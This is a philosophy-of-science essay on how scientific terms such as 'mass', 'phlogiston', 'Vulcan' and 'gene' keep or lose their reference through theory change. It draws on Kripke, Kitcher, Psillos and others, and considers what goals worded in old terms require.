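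Since Charcot was wrong about a common cause, one could also say that his word "hysteria" failed to refer. Ludwig takes this as a reason not to draw a sharp line between reference failure and redescription. He compares Charcot with Franz Joseph Gall, who around 1800 assigned traits such as faithfulness and good humour to areas of the brain and claimed to detect them from the shape of the skull. Gall was right that different areas of the brain do different things. But his method was worthless without the claim about skulls, whereas Charcot's colleagues could go on describing and treating symptoms without his theory of their cause. Ludwig places both cases on a gradual scale, from terms that scientists drop because everything people assumed about the object was false to terms they drop only because they prefer a different classification. Gall's case lies nearer the first end and Charcot's nearer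 the second.

A word can also move along the scale, and Ludwig's example is "race". Many nineteenth-century biologists wrongly thought that human races had essences and differed greatly in their mental abilities. After the Second World War, geneticists such as Theodosius Dobzhansky defined races more modestly, as populations that differ in how common certain genes are. In 1962 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone did not dispute Dobzhansky's data, but objected that this definition would make the difference between two Sardinian towns fifty kilometres apart a racial one. Richard Lewontin found in 1972 that racial classification accounts for only 6.3 per cent of human genetic diversity, while 85.4 per cent lies within single populations. Some later authors have defined races by the clusters that appear when one compares many genes at once.

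Ludwig concludes that once someone defines race, research can show whether races in that sense exist, but that choosing the definition is partly a matter of values. He cites a survey of genetic, medical and epidemiological journals in which American authors used race as a category more or less constantly, while Israeli authors, who had access to the same findings, used it in only one article between 1946 and 2003.

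### Jade

Jade is a simpler case, because nobody had to give up a theory. For thousands of years Chinese carvers worked nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In the eighteenth century, traders began importing large amounts of a different green stone from Burma, now known to be jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Jadeite is more than a tenth denser than nephrite and slightly harder. The French mineralogist Alexis Damour established the chemical difference in 1863, but both stones still count as jade.

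Putnam mentioned jade in 1975 as a word that turned out to cover two minerals. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued in 2004 that the history is more awkward for the causal theory than Putnam realised. Chinese jade workers could tell that the Burmese stone was new and different, but they came to accept it as jade anyway. If their word already referred to whatever shares the hidden nature of the old samples, accepting it was a mistake. LaPorte thinks neither accepting nor refusing the name would have been a mistake, because earlier use had left the question open. He holds that when scientists announce what a kind of thing really is, they have often both discovered a fact and made a vague word more exact.

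### Two candidates for Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field found a similar gap in physics. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) he argued that there was no fact about which of two quantities Newton's "mass" referred to, because special relativity contains two that fit it about equally well. A body's rest mass, or proper mass, is the same whatever its speed. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and it grows with speed:

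relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the rest mass, v is the speed and c is the speed of light, about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. For a 1 kg body moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36, so √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8 and the relativistic mass is 1.25 kg.

In Newton's physics, a body's mass does not change as it speeds up, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Rest mass fits the first claim but not the second. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 1.8 × 10⁸ metres per second has a momentum of 2.25 × 10⁸ kg m/s, which is its relativistic mass of 1.25 kg times its velocity. Multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives only 1.8 × 10⁸ kg m/s.

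A third requirement is that masses add up. Suppose two 1 kg bodies collide head-on, each at 0.6 of the speed of light, and stick together without losing any energy. The resulting lump is at rest and has a mass of 2.5 kg. That is the sum of the two relativistic masses, but the rest masses add up to only 2 kg.

| Claim in Newton's physics | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False |
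| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| The lump's mass is the sum of the masses that formed it | False | True |

Frank Wilczek explains in *Origins of Mass* (2012) that Newton thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body and assumed that motion does not change it. The first idea suggests that masses should add up, which favours relativistic mass, while the second favours rest mass.

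The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field as concluding that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to both quantities. A Newtonian sentence is then true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. For example, "Of two bodies moving at the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum" is true. Each claim in the table is neither true nor false alone. But Field can still say that Newton was wrong, because the conjunction of the first two claims is false on both readings.

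Others think that Newton was referring to rest mass all along. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes this view, on which physicists have since discovered that the rest mass of a whole need not equal the sum of the rest masses of its parts. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, also argues against the idea that "mass" changed its referent.

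Some physicists have campaigned against relativistic mass for decades. Petkov, who has little sympathy with the campaign, traces it in *On Relativistic Mass* to an article that quoted a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against the concept. Lev Okun, in *The theory of relativity and the Pythagorean theorem* (2008), blames the concept on authors who insist on keeping the old formula for momentum. He notes that physicists could have given energy divided by c² its own name, perhaps "inertia", but preferred not to introduce new quantities. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) likewise attributes speed-dependent mass to an unnecessary reading of the formulas.

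These are good reasons for physicists to use "mass" as they now do, but they don't show what the word referred to in 1687, when nobody had any reason to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. For a one-tonne car at 30 metres per second, the two differ by only about five billionths of a gram.

Norton (2017) argues, in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, that a word can keep its referent through a large change of theory if there is no other candidate nearby. If coins weigh about 5 grams each, a bag of them that weighs 52 grams must contain ten, because there is no such thing as 10.4 coins. "Oxygen" is like this bag, since no other gas comes close to behaving as Lavoisier's did. Norton also argues that Kuhn's claim that "mass" changed its referent depends on there being another candidate nearby. With Field's two quantities, "mass" is more like a bag that weighs 52.5 grams, which could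 as easily contain ten coins as eleven.

### Whether there is a correct theory of reference

Ron Mallon, Edouard Machery, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich go further than Field and doubt that there is one correct theory of reference to settle such cases. In 2004 they published an experiment based on a story of Kripke's. The speaker in the story has heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem in logic. In fact a man named Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. The researchers asked students whether the speaker, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the thief, as the causal theory implies, or about Schmidt, as the descriptive theory implies. Students in New Jersey chose the thief somewhat more than half the time, and students in Hong Kong about a third of the time.

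Ludwig sets out an argument that several philosophers have drawn from evidence that intuitions about reference vary between cultures. According to the argument, theories of reference depend on people's intuitions about cases, and nothing further justifies one set of intuitions over another, so several theories are equally acceptable and none is the correct one. Mallon and his colleagues accept the consequence that an eliminativist with a descriptive theory can truly say that beliefs do not exist, while someone with a causal theory can truly say that they do.

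The weakest step is the claim that nothing further could justify one set of intuitions over another. People's first answers to probability puzzles also vary, and some are wrong. Chalmers would give weight only to what people say after they have learned the facts and thought carefully. But specialists disagree too. Sankey says that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, whereas Lewowicz and Ladyman, in different ways, think that at least some of the phlogiston chemists' terms referred.

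Ludwig doesn't need to settle this, because he thinks scientists can discuss what to eliminate without a theory of reference. People who disagree about beliefs can argue over how well commonsense psychology explains behaviour, which is an empirical question, and whether a vocabulary taken from neuroscience would serve better, which is a question about concepts. If they agreed on both and still disputed whether "belief" refers, they would have little left to argue about. This seems right for scientists, who can choose new words as they go, but it is less helpful to someone who has to carry out an instruction that contains the old word.

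### What a goal's wording leaves open

In some cases there is nothing to decide. James Cook charted Sandy Island, in the Coral Sea, in 1774. It stayed on maps and in data sets until 2012, when a scientific expedition confirmed that it did not exist. A captain ordered to land on Sandy Island cannot do so, whichever theory of reference is correct.

Suppose instead that someone in 1890 left money to a hospital for the cure of hysteria. The trustees have real patients to help, but the wording doesn't specify which ones. They could pay for everyone whom a doctor of 1890 would have called hysterical, including people who turn out to have epilepsy or syphilis. Or they could pay only for patients with functional neurological symptom disorder, on the ground that the others never had hysteria. Neurologists can tell the trustees what is wrong with each patient, but the trustees would still have to decide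 whom the money is for.

An engineer might be told to keep a body's mass below 1.2 kg while accelerating it to 0.6 of the speed of light. If the body's rest mass is 1 kg, its relativistic mass at that speed is 1.25 kg, so the engineer has complied if "mass" means rest mass and failed if it means relativistic mass. No further physics will show which reading is right, but it would help to know what the limit is for. Rest mass matters if the limit is there to save metal. If it is there to protect whatever the body might hit, the difference between the two masses matters, because that 0.25 kg corresponds to the body's kinetic energy, 2.25 × 10¹⁶ joules, or more than five megatons of TNT.

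Sometimes the person who set a goal had no purpose that would settle whether something new meets it. A patron in eighteenth-century China who ordered a jade cup and received one carved from the new Burmese stone might never have considered whether that stone would do. He could accept the cup or send it back, but either way he would be making a new decision rather than reporting what he had wanted when he ordered it.

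## Whether pointing or theorising introduced the term

Carvers introduced the word "jade" for a stone they could handle, whereas chemists introduced "phlogiston" for a substance they posited to explain burning, which turned out not to exist. The causal theory of reference works best for words like "jade" and the descriptive theory for words like "phlogiston". The way people introduced a term might therefore predict whether it keeps its reference when the science changes.

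### Samples and descriptions together

Michael Devitt wrote that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, objects that something in the world always prompts people to introduce a word. By Devitt's rule, "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen and no theoretical term could ever fail to refer, so Stich's complaint about Lycan's view applies here too. Devitt suggested limiting the rule to "appropriate" aspects of reality, but Cummiskey replies that this doesn't help until someone explains what makes an aspect appropriate.

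Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, answers that Kripke never held such a rule. Kripke's causal chain links later speakers to earlier ones. It need not reach the object, because the first speaker may pick out the object by describing it. If nothing fits the description, the name is empty from the start. Raatikainen compares "phlogiston" with "Jack the Ripper", which Kripke took to mean roughly whoever committed certain murders. If every victim had a different killer, Jack the Ripper did not exist. This seems a fair reading of Kripke, and it narrows the dispute to which terms depend on a description and how much of that description must be true.

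Berent Enç argued in 1976 that new theoretical terms need a description, because they usually stand for things that nobody can point to. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* adapts one of Enç's examples. A gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and calls the culprit Snowwhite. The next morning he finds his teacup broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has already inferred something about Snowwhite, perhaps from tooth marks.

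Nola (1980), in *Fixing the Reference of Theoretical Terms*, holds that "whatever causes these effects" is not a well-formed definition. On his account, the people who introduce a term credit the kind it names with a particular causal power, which produces the effects in particular circumstances. In 1600 William Gilbert supposed that rubbed amber attracts chaff by giving off "electric effluvia", a fine vapour. Amber does attract chaff, but no vapour causes the attraction, so the term refers to nothing. Hao notes the odd consequence that if a power fixes a term's reference, people can know without any experiment that the thing has that power. Hao's solution is to treat the description as a way of picking out the referent, and later speakers can forget the description. Physicists introduced "beta particle" and "electron" through different experiments, not knowing that both terms referred to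 the same things.

Fred Kroon and David Lewis proposed putting the causal chain itself into the description, so that a name refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to the speaker's use of it. Raatikainen objects that this view inherits every difficulty of the causal theory, since it relies on the same relation. In *Ramsification, reference fixing and incommensurability* (2001), Kroon and Nola return to Lewis's method of Ramsey sentences and amend it, partly to answer Stich's argument that theories of reference cannot settle anything in the philosophy of science.

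In 1999 Stathis Psillos proposed that the description that fixes a term's reference should include only the properties by which the thing was supposed to produce its effects. He called this the core causal description. A description that included everything scientists believed about the thing would fit almost nothing, while one that included too little would fit almost anything. His main example is the luminiferous ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travels. They needed something that carried light at a finite speed and held its energy on the way, so the core description included these properties but not George Green's theory that the ether is an elastic solid. Since the electromagnetic field carries light and holds its energy, Psillos concludes that "ether" referred to the field.

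Critics can reply that being a medium through which the Earth moves was also central to the ether, and Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no effects of that motion when they looked for them in 1887. So the answer depends on which properties count as core, and Psillos chose them knowing which had lasted. In *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), he relaxed his conditions so that the properties in the description must pick out the kind but need not be essential to it.

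In 2000 Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher gave samples a larger role. Suppose people introduce "gold" with nuggets and coins as samples, and with pyrite and brass as foils, things the word is meant to exclude. They also associate the word with a list of properties, such as being yellow, staying bright and flattening under a hammer. Every sample has all of these, but pyrite shatters and brass tarnishes. "Gold" then refers to whatever inner constitution helps to cause each property in each sample and is absent from the foils. It need only be a partial cause, because a coin's colour also depends on the copper mixed into it. Foils also help with the qua problem, since someone who points to a tiger as a sample and a leopard as a foil cannot be naming the cat family.

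Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, thinks that mixed accounts, which require a description as well as pointing, lead to a regress. If people need a true description such as "that species of animal" to name cats, they must already have a word for animals, and they need another description to fix its reference. But children learn "dog" before "animal". He argues that pointing at a cat is enough, because being a cat explains most of what one sees, including the whiskers and the hunting, whereas being a mammal explains much less. This excludes only the broader kinds. Being a Siamese explains whatever being a cat explains, and the blue eyes as well, so a person whose first cat was a Siamese would seem to have named the breed. Some description or foil therefore still seems necessary to pick out the species.

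### Priestley's dephlogisticated air

Priestley thought that breathing, like burning, adds phlogiston to the air, and he called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" because he took it to be air without phlogiston. Nothing fits that description. Yet he breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light and easy for some time afterwards, and his report seems to have referred to something real.

Kitcher's solution is that the phrase referred on some occasions and not on others. Kitcher (1982), *Genes*, explains that each use of a word goes back to an initiating event, in which somebody either was in causal contact with a thing or meant whatever fits a certain description. The word's reference potential is the set of initiating events that its speakers accept. To find out what a speaker referred to, a historian looks for the hypothesis that best explains why the speaker said it. Scientists usually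 intend to refer to what others refer to, to natural kinds, and to something they can specify. When these intentions conflict, different ones may prevail on different occasions.

On Kitcher's account, Priestley referred to oxygen when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air", because his isolating the gas fixed the reference of that use of the phrase. When he used the phrase for whatever air lacks phlogiston, he referred to nothing. Kitcher can also explain how a word's meaning changes gradually. Scientists add new ways of fixing its reference and give up others, and may eventually accept none of the original ones.

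It is hard to tell which uses relied on pointing and which on theory. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, quotes Psillos's objection that Priestley had no dominant intention on any of these occasions. Priestley believed that the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston, so he meant both the gas and air without phlogiston, and he would have made the same statements about the gas however he identified it.

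Christina McLeish calls this the discrimination problem and argues that it has no solution. If historians sort the uses by what modern chemists know, they make Priestley's success in referring depend on what other people know. If they go by physical facts, such as what was in the jar, the qua problem returns, because the same contents were a gas, an element and a sample of impure oxygen. They could instead ask what Priestley would have said if he had known the truth, but McLeish doubts that there is always a fact about this and sees no reason why it should determine what he actually referred to. Priestley did hear Lavoisier's case, and he kept his own name for the gas.

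Hao defends a version of Kitcher's distinction with an example by Keith Donnellan. A party guest who asks about the man drinking a martini refers to the man she is looking at, even if his glass contains water. The chairman of a teetotallers' union has only heard that someone at the union's party is drinking a martini. If nobody is, he refers to no one when he asks about the man drinking a martini. Hao compares Priestley to the chairman in the period before Priestley isolated the gas, and to the guest whenever he was describing his experiments. She admits that other uses of the term are ambiguous. That seems right, so a historian can sort the clear cases without hindsight, but not those in which Priestley was theorising about the gas in front of him.

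A hospital that ordered dephlogisticated air in 1780 could have obtained oxygen by following Priestley's recipe. If its governors had asked him to remove the phlogiston from the air in a crowded ward, he could not have done so, because phlogiston does not exist, but opening a window would have served their purpose.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the 1840s, its position differed from astronomers' tables by about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet must be. John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently reached a similar result. Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received Le Verrier's prediction by letter on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet,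 now called Neptune, within one degree of the predicted place.

Much of Le Verrier's description was false. He put the planet's mean distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's and calculated that it could not be less than 35, but it is 30. He also made the planet about twice as heavy as it is, and the extra mass roughly offset the extra distance during the years when Neptune's effect on Uranus was strongest. In 1847 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that Neptune was therefore not the planet Le Verrier had predicted, and that Galle had found it by a happy accident. Few people now agree with him. Neptune is a planet, and it disturbs Uranus in the way that led Le Verrier to posit it, so it satisfies the part of the description that mattered.

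Mercury's orbit was also puzzling. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier announced that it was moving too fast by 38 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree, per century. He suggested that another planet, or a group of small bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, then wrote that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him without warning, questioned him and was convinced. The planet was named Vulcan and was thought to orbit the Sun in a little under 20 days. Le Verrier calculated that it was too small to account for the whole effect, so there would have to be others.

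Astronomers looked for Vulcan for half a century. They did not see it cross the Sun on dates when Le Verrier had said it might, and he died in 1877 still believing in it. Two American observers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Photographs of eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no such planet. In November 1915 Einstein calculated from his new theory of gravity that Mercury's orbit should turn by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, the figure astronomers had by then settled on.

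"Neptune" and "Vulcan" were introduced in nearly the same way. Raatikainen cites Kripke's suggestion that "Neptune" may have started as a name for the planet that causes certain discrepancies in the orbits of other planets. In both cases the word "planet" was essential. If "Vulcan" had named whatever makes Mercury's orbit turn too fast, it would have referred to the curvature of space and time near the Sun, and astronomers would have had nothing to look for with a telescope. An astronomer who set out to observe Vulcan in 1860 had the same kind of goal as Galle, and relied on the work of the same man, Le Verrier, whose prediction of Neptune had succeeded. The astronomer could not have learned from the wording of his goal that Vulcan did not exist.

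### Electrons and bad air

Some posits turn out to exist even though nobody can see them through a telescope. In 1891 George Johnstone Stoney coined "electron" for a fixed amount of electric charge. Six years later J. J. Thomson showed that cathode rays, which cross a nearly evacuated glass tube, consist of negatively charged particles. Their mass-to-charge ratio was about 1,400 times smaller than a hydrogen ion's by Hao's figure, and 1,836 times smaller by the modern one. Thomson called the particles corpuscles, but other physicists applied Stoney's word to them.

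Physicists at the time assumed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at every moment, which quantum theorists later denied. Hao argues that this error did not matter, because scientists fix the reference of such a term under particular experimental conditions, and under those conditions their description can be exactly true. In a cloud chamber, an electron leaves a trail of droplets perhaps a tenth of a millimetre wide. By the uncertainty principle, locating an electron that closely makes its speed uncertain by at least 0.6 m/s, which is negligible for a particle travelling at a hundred million m/s. By contrast, no experimental conditions would make Stahl's description of phlogiston true.

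"Malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air". Well into the nineteenth century, English-speaking doctors used it mainly for an unhealthy vapour they thought rose from marshes, and only later for the fever itself. In 1880 Charles Laveran saw the parasite that causes the fever in a patient's blood, and in 1897 Ronald Ross found malaria parasites developing in mosquitoes. Two British doctors then spent the malarial season of 1900 in a mosquito-proof hut near Rome, where they breathed the night air and stayed well.

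"Malaria" failed as a name for the vapour, which had been posited in a theory, but survived as a name for the fever because doctors could point to patients. People whose goal was to get rid of malaria had even been doing some of the right things, since draining marshes removed the water in which the mosquitoes bred and closing the windows at night kept the mosquitoes out.

### Phenomena and their explainers

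The mixed accounts suggest that terms introduced by pointing should tend to survive, because people who point at something at least have samples of it. Terms for posits should be at greater risk, because their descriptions have to be true of something nobody has yet found. Another possible predictor is whether a word names a phenomenon or what was supposed to explain it. "Burning", "heat" and "life" have lasted longer than "phlogiston", "caloric" and "vital force".

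| Term | How people introduced it | Was it for an explainer? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Pointing at pieces of metal | No | Survives, as element 79 |
| Planet | Pointing at lights that move among the stars | No | Survives; astronomers added the Earth and removed the Sun and Moon |
| Acid | Pointing at sour substances | No | Survives, with a new definition |
| Malaria (the fever) | Pointing at patients | No | Survives |
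| Hysteria | Pointing at patients | No | No longer a diagnosis; the patients have others |
| Canals of Mars | Pointing through a telescope | No | Out of use; there are no canals |
| Witch | Pointing at accused people | Yes, of illness and bad luck | Widely thought empty |
| Phlogiston | Description | Yes, of burning | Out of use |
| Luminiferous ether | Description | Yes, of how light travels | Out of use, though Psillos thinks that it referred |
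| Neptune | Description | Yes, of Uranus's motion | Survives |
| Vulcan | Description | Yes, of Mercury's motion | Out of use |
| Electron | Description | Yes, of electrical effects | Survives |
| Neutrino | Description | Yes, of energy missing from radioactive decay | Survives |

Four of the seven terms introduced by pointing survive, as do three of the six introduced by description, which is hardly a difference. But philosophers write about difficult cases, and a list of ordinary words such as "salt", "thunder" and "dog" would favour pointing overwhelmingly.

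Theorising introduced "Vulcan", and when astronomers gave it up they had nothing in the sky to observe in its place. Pointing at patients introduced "hysteria", and psychiatrists still had the patients after they gave up the term. Giovanni Schiaparelli's Martian canals are an exception among terms introduced by pointing. He drew them as narrow lines from 1877 onwards, but astronomers with better telescopes saw irregular patches instead. A person can therefore try to point at a thing when nothing of that kind is there.

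"Witch" separates the two predictors. Accusers could point to people, but they used the word to explain dead cattle and sick children. Reinikainen argues that the word failed because nothing in the accused themselves made them a distinct kind. He suggests that if most of them had really had strange powers, from Martian technology rather than the Devil, people might say that witches were real after all. So the word might have survived a false description if the accused had shared a nature.

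The second predictor gives the right answer for "witch" and explains the two histories of "malaria". It works because scientists who replace a theory usually want to explain the same phenomenon, so they still need a word for it. A goal stated with a word for a phenomenon is therefore more likely to survive a change of theory. The goal of preventing burning still made sense after Lavoisier, but the goal of keeping phlogiston in a piece of wood did not, even though either goal could lead someone to pour water on the wood.

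It isn't always clear whether a word names a phenomenon or something posited to explain one. People can see that things fall, but Newton used gravitational force to explain both falling and the orbits of the planets. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) lists "gravitational force" with "phlogiston" and "luminiferous ether" among terms of successful past theories that appear not to refer. Engineers still use the term every day. An architect who wants a roof to withstand gravity has a perfectly good goal whether or not "gravitational force" refers, because she needs the roof not to fall.

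### How hindsight biases the table

Someone filling in the table at the time would have classified some of the terms differently. A chemist in 1790 might well have classified "caloric" as a word introduced by pointing, since he could have held his hand near a stove and said that he was feeling caloric, just as Priestley could hold up a jar of gas. Knowing that only oxygen exists makes it easier to say that chemists pointed to oxygen but only described caloric. If people classify terms after learning what became of them, the two columns will match more closely than they should.

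The choice of examples similarly makes posits look riskier than they are, and pointing safer. Well-known failures such as phlogiston stay in textbooks as warnings, while successful posits soon stop looking like posits. Few people now remember that insulin began as one. Words that people introduced by pointing and later dropped, such as many old names for diseases, are easy to forget.

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of reference should avoid hindsight. Rivat wants a rule that scientists can apply while a theory is still in use. On Hao's account of the rule, scientists should trust a term within the range of conditions where they can estimate that the theory is accurate, and assume that the term does not refer beyond that range until they have evidence that it does. This works for "electron", but Hao objects that it does not work for "dephlogisticated air", because the theory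 behind that term was wrong under all conditions. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, accept hindsight and hold that later theorists help to settle what an earlier term referred to. This makes historians' work easier, but people who have to act on a goal now cannot consult later theorists.

Physicists posit dark matter because galaxies rotate as though they contained much more mass than anyone can see. Most expect to find a new kind of particle, in which case the term would turn out to refer to something, as "Neptune" and "neutrino" did. A minority would rather change the law of gravity, as Einstein did to explain Mercury's orbit.

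## The gene: one word, several successors

A scientific term can turn out to name one thing, as "Neptune" did, or nothing, as "Vulcan" did. It can also turn out to correspond to several real things, each of which fits part of what people had said, as happened with "gene". Biologists kept the word, but no single item in molecular biology is what it used to name.

### Mendel's factors

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed a round-seeded variety of pea with a wrinkled-seeded one. All the hybrid seeds were round. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

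Mendel published his explanation in 1866. In modern notation, each plant has two factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and each factor is either R or r. One R is enough to make a seed round. A hybrid is Rr, so half its pollen grains and half its egg cells carry R, and the rest carry r. If pollen and eggs meet at random, a quarter of the seeds are RR, half are Rr and a quarter are rr, which gives three round seeds for every wrinkled one. The theory also predicts that two out of three round seeds are Rr. Mendel grew 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 372 bore both kinds of seed and 193 bore only round ones, a ratio of 1.93 to 1.

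Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" for such factors in 1909. Sterelny and Griffiths explain in *Sex and Death* (1999) that Mendelian genetics defines genes, and their variants, called alleles, by their effects on an organism's traits and not by their physical structure. A geneticist could therefore work without any opinion about what genes are made of. Thomas Hunt Morgan won the 1933 Nobel Prize for his group's finding that genes lie along chromosomes. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, he said that geneticists did not agree whether genes were "real or purely fictitious", and that it made no difference to their experiments.

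### The wrinkled pea

In 1990 Madan Bhattacharyya and four colleagues identified Mendel's factor for seed shape. According to Iowa State University's *Molecular basis of two traits studied by Mendel* (2023), they started from an enzyme that adds branches to starch molecules. The enzyme was present in the developing embryos of round-seeded peas but not wrinkled-seeded ones. They used an antibody to the enzyme to find its gene, and saw that wrinkled peas made an unusually long RNA copy of it. In wrinkled peas, the gene's coding sequence contains an insertion of about 800 bases (the units of DNA) that resembles a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move from place to place.

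Without the enzyme, a pea makes less starch and stores more sugar. The sugar draws in water, so the seed swells, and when it dries it shrinks and wrinkles. One working copy of the gene makes enough enzyme to prevent this, so R is dominant and Mendel's ratio still follows.

This is an excellent reduction, but it shows that "the factor for wrinkled seeds" was a misleading phrase. Nothing in the pea has the function of making it wrinkled. The r factor is a broken copy of a gene for a starch enzyme, and a breeder who deleted it would still get wrinkled peas.

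The phrase also fits more than one thing. *Genetic variation controlling wrinkled seed phenotypes in Pisum: how lucky was Mendel?* reports a search through a collection of peas for other causes of wrinkling. All but two of the wrinkled variants had either the insertion in r or a mutation at a second location. Mendel's own peas most likely had the insertion, so a causal theorist can say that he was referring to r, whatever other peas contain. For someone who means "whatever makes peas wrinkled", there are at least two candidates for the referent.

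### Benzer's three units

A breeder can tell the two kinds of wrinkled pea apart without chemistry by crossing them. If the parents are of different kinds, all the seeds are round, because each parent supplies a working copy of the gene that is broken in the other. If both parents have the same broken gene, all the seeds are wrinkled.

In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer made this sort of comparison into a precise test by infecting bacteria with two mutant strains of a virus at once. If the mutations damaged different functional units, each strain made what the other could not, and the viruses multiplied. If they damaged the same unit, neither strain could make its product, and the infection failed. As a control, he used an infection in which one strain carried both mutations and the other was undamaged. This comparison is called the cis-trans test. Benzer called the unit it identifies a cistron,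 and he found two cistrons in the region he studied.

He also found that the virus could exchange pieces of DNA within a cistron. Geneticists had often pictured genes as beads on a string, which could change places with their counterparts on a matching chromosome but did not break. Benzer mapped about 300 separate sites of mutation inside his two beads. He therefore proposed three words:

| Unit | What it is | Size |
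|---|---|---|
| Cistron | Smallest stretch that works as a whole | Often a thousand or more pairs of bases |
| Muton | Smallest stretch whose alteration makes a mutant | One pair |
| Recon | Smallest stretch that can be exchanged | One pair |

As Kitcher points out, most classical geneticists, including Hermann Muller, who studied mutation more than anyone else, thought that a mutation changed only part of a gene. They confused the unit of function with the unit of exchange, but textbook accounts often wrongly say that they equated both with the unit of mutation.

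The result of the cis-trans test depends on which traits one looks at, so the test does not settle what a functional unit is. Suppose two mutations in the same cistron each produce a faulty enzyme that still works fairly well. An organism with one of each may look normal, and the test will then assign the mutations to different cistrons, while a biochemist who examined the enzymes would assign them to the same one.

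### Genes inside genes

For a time it seemed that "gene" would simply come to mean a cistron, a continuous stretch of DNA with the instructions for one protein chain. In the 1970s biologists found that many genes do not fit this definition.

In a small virus called φX174, one gene lies entirely inside another. Cells read DNA in groups of three bases, and the two genes group the same bases differently, so one stretch of DNA codes for two unrelated proteins. In 1977 researchers discovered that the genes of animals and their viruses come in pieces. The cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, cuts out sections called introns, and joins the rest, often in more than one possible way. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* has four sets of alternative sections, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and the cell uses one from each. This allows 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins from a stretch of DNA that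 may or may not count as one gene.

Other stretches of DNA make no protein, but control when and where a cell uses a gene that does. People who inherit certain mutations in one of these stretches often have an extra thumb, and the trait passes through families as Mendel's theory predicts for a single dominant gene. The sequence lies inside an intron of a gene that has nothing to do with thumbs, and it controls another gene about a million bases away. A doctor drawing a family tree would count it as the gene for extra thumbs, while a molecular biologist would classify it as a regulatory sequence and not a gene.

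### Whether molecular biology reduced genetics

In the late 1960s Kenneth Schaffner argued that molecular biologists were reducing classical genetics in roughly Nagel's sense, by using bridge laws to derive a corrected version of it. Kitcher (1984) replied in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences* that such a reduction needs three things that genetics lacks.

First, this kind of reduction needs laws to derive. Mendel's second law says that organisms pass on genes for different traits independently of each other, which is false of genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Geneticists could restrict the law to genes on different chromosomes, but they have little use for it, because they can follow the chromosomes through meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and work out each case directly. This also covers exceptions such as the "t" allele in house mice, which a male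 with one copy should pass to half his sperm but passes to about 95 per cent.

Second, it needs a bridge law that defines a gene in molecular terms. Length cannot define a gene, because genes vary in length and, for any length, some stretches of DNA are not genes. Defining a gene as whatever lies between a signal to start copying and a signal to stop also fails, because some regulatory genes are never copied into RNA. Kitcher argues that even a list of the sequences of every gene that has ever existed would not be enough, because a law must also cover genes that might have existed.

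Third, the derivation has to explain something. Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently because chromosomes pair up and one member of each pair goes to each egg or sperm. Kitcher thinks this is the whole explanation and that molecular detail would obscure it. Things can pair and separate through electromagnetic forces, nuclear forces or gravity, so such processes have nothing in common chemically.

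The argument also affected debates about psychology. Waters, in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, notes that Patricia Churchland compared the supposed elimination of the classical gene with the elimination she expected for everyday psychology. Patricia Kitcher used the same case to argue that psychology would stay independent of the sciences below it.

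Waters thinks both relied on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* sets out his reply. Classical geneticists never believed that genes match traits neatly. Critics of reduction assumed that classical genetics had shown such a match, and complained that the path from DNA to a trait such as red eyes is hopelessly complicated by comparison. Alfred Sturtevant, a student of Morgan's, wrote that red eyes in fruit flies need at least five genes and probably many more, although a difference in a single gene separates red eyes from white. Classical geneticists claimed instead that a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait, given a particular genetic background and environment. Molecular biologists routinely identify such differences in DNA, as they did with the pea.

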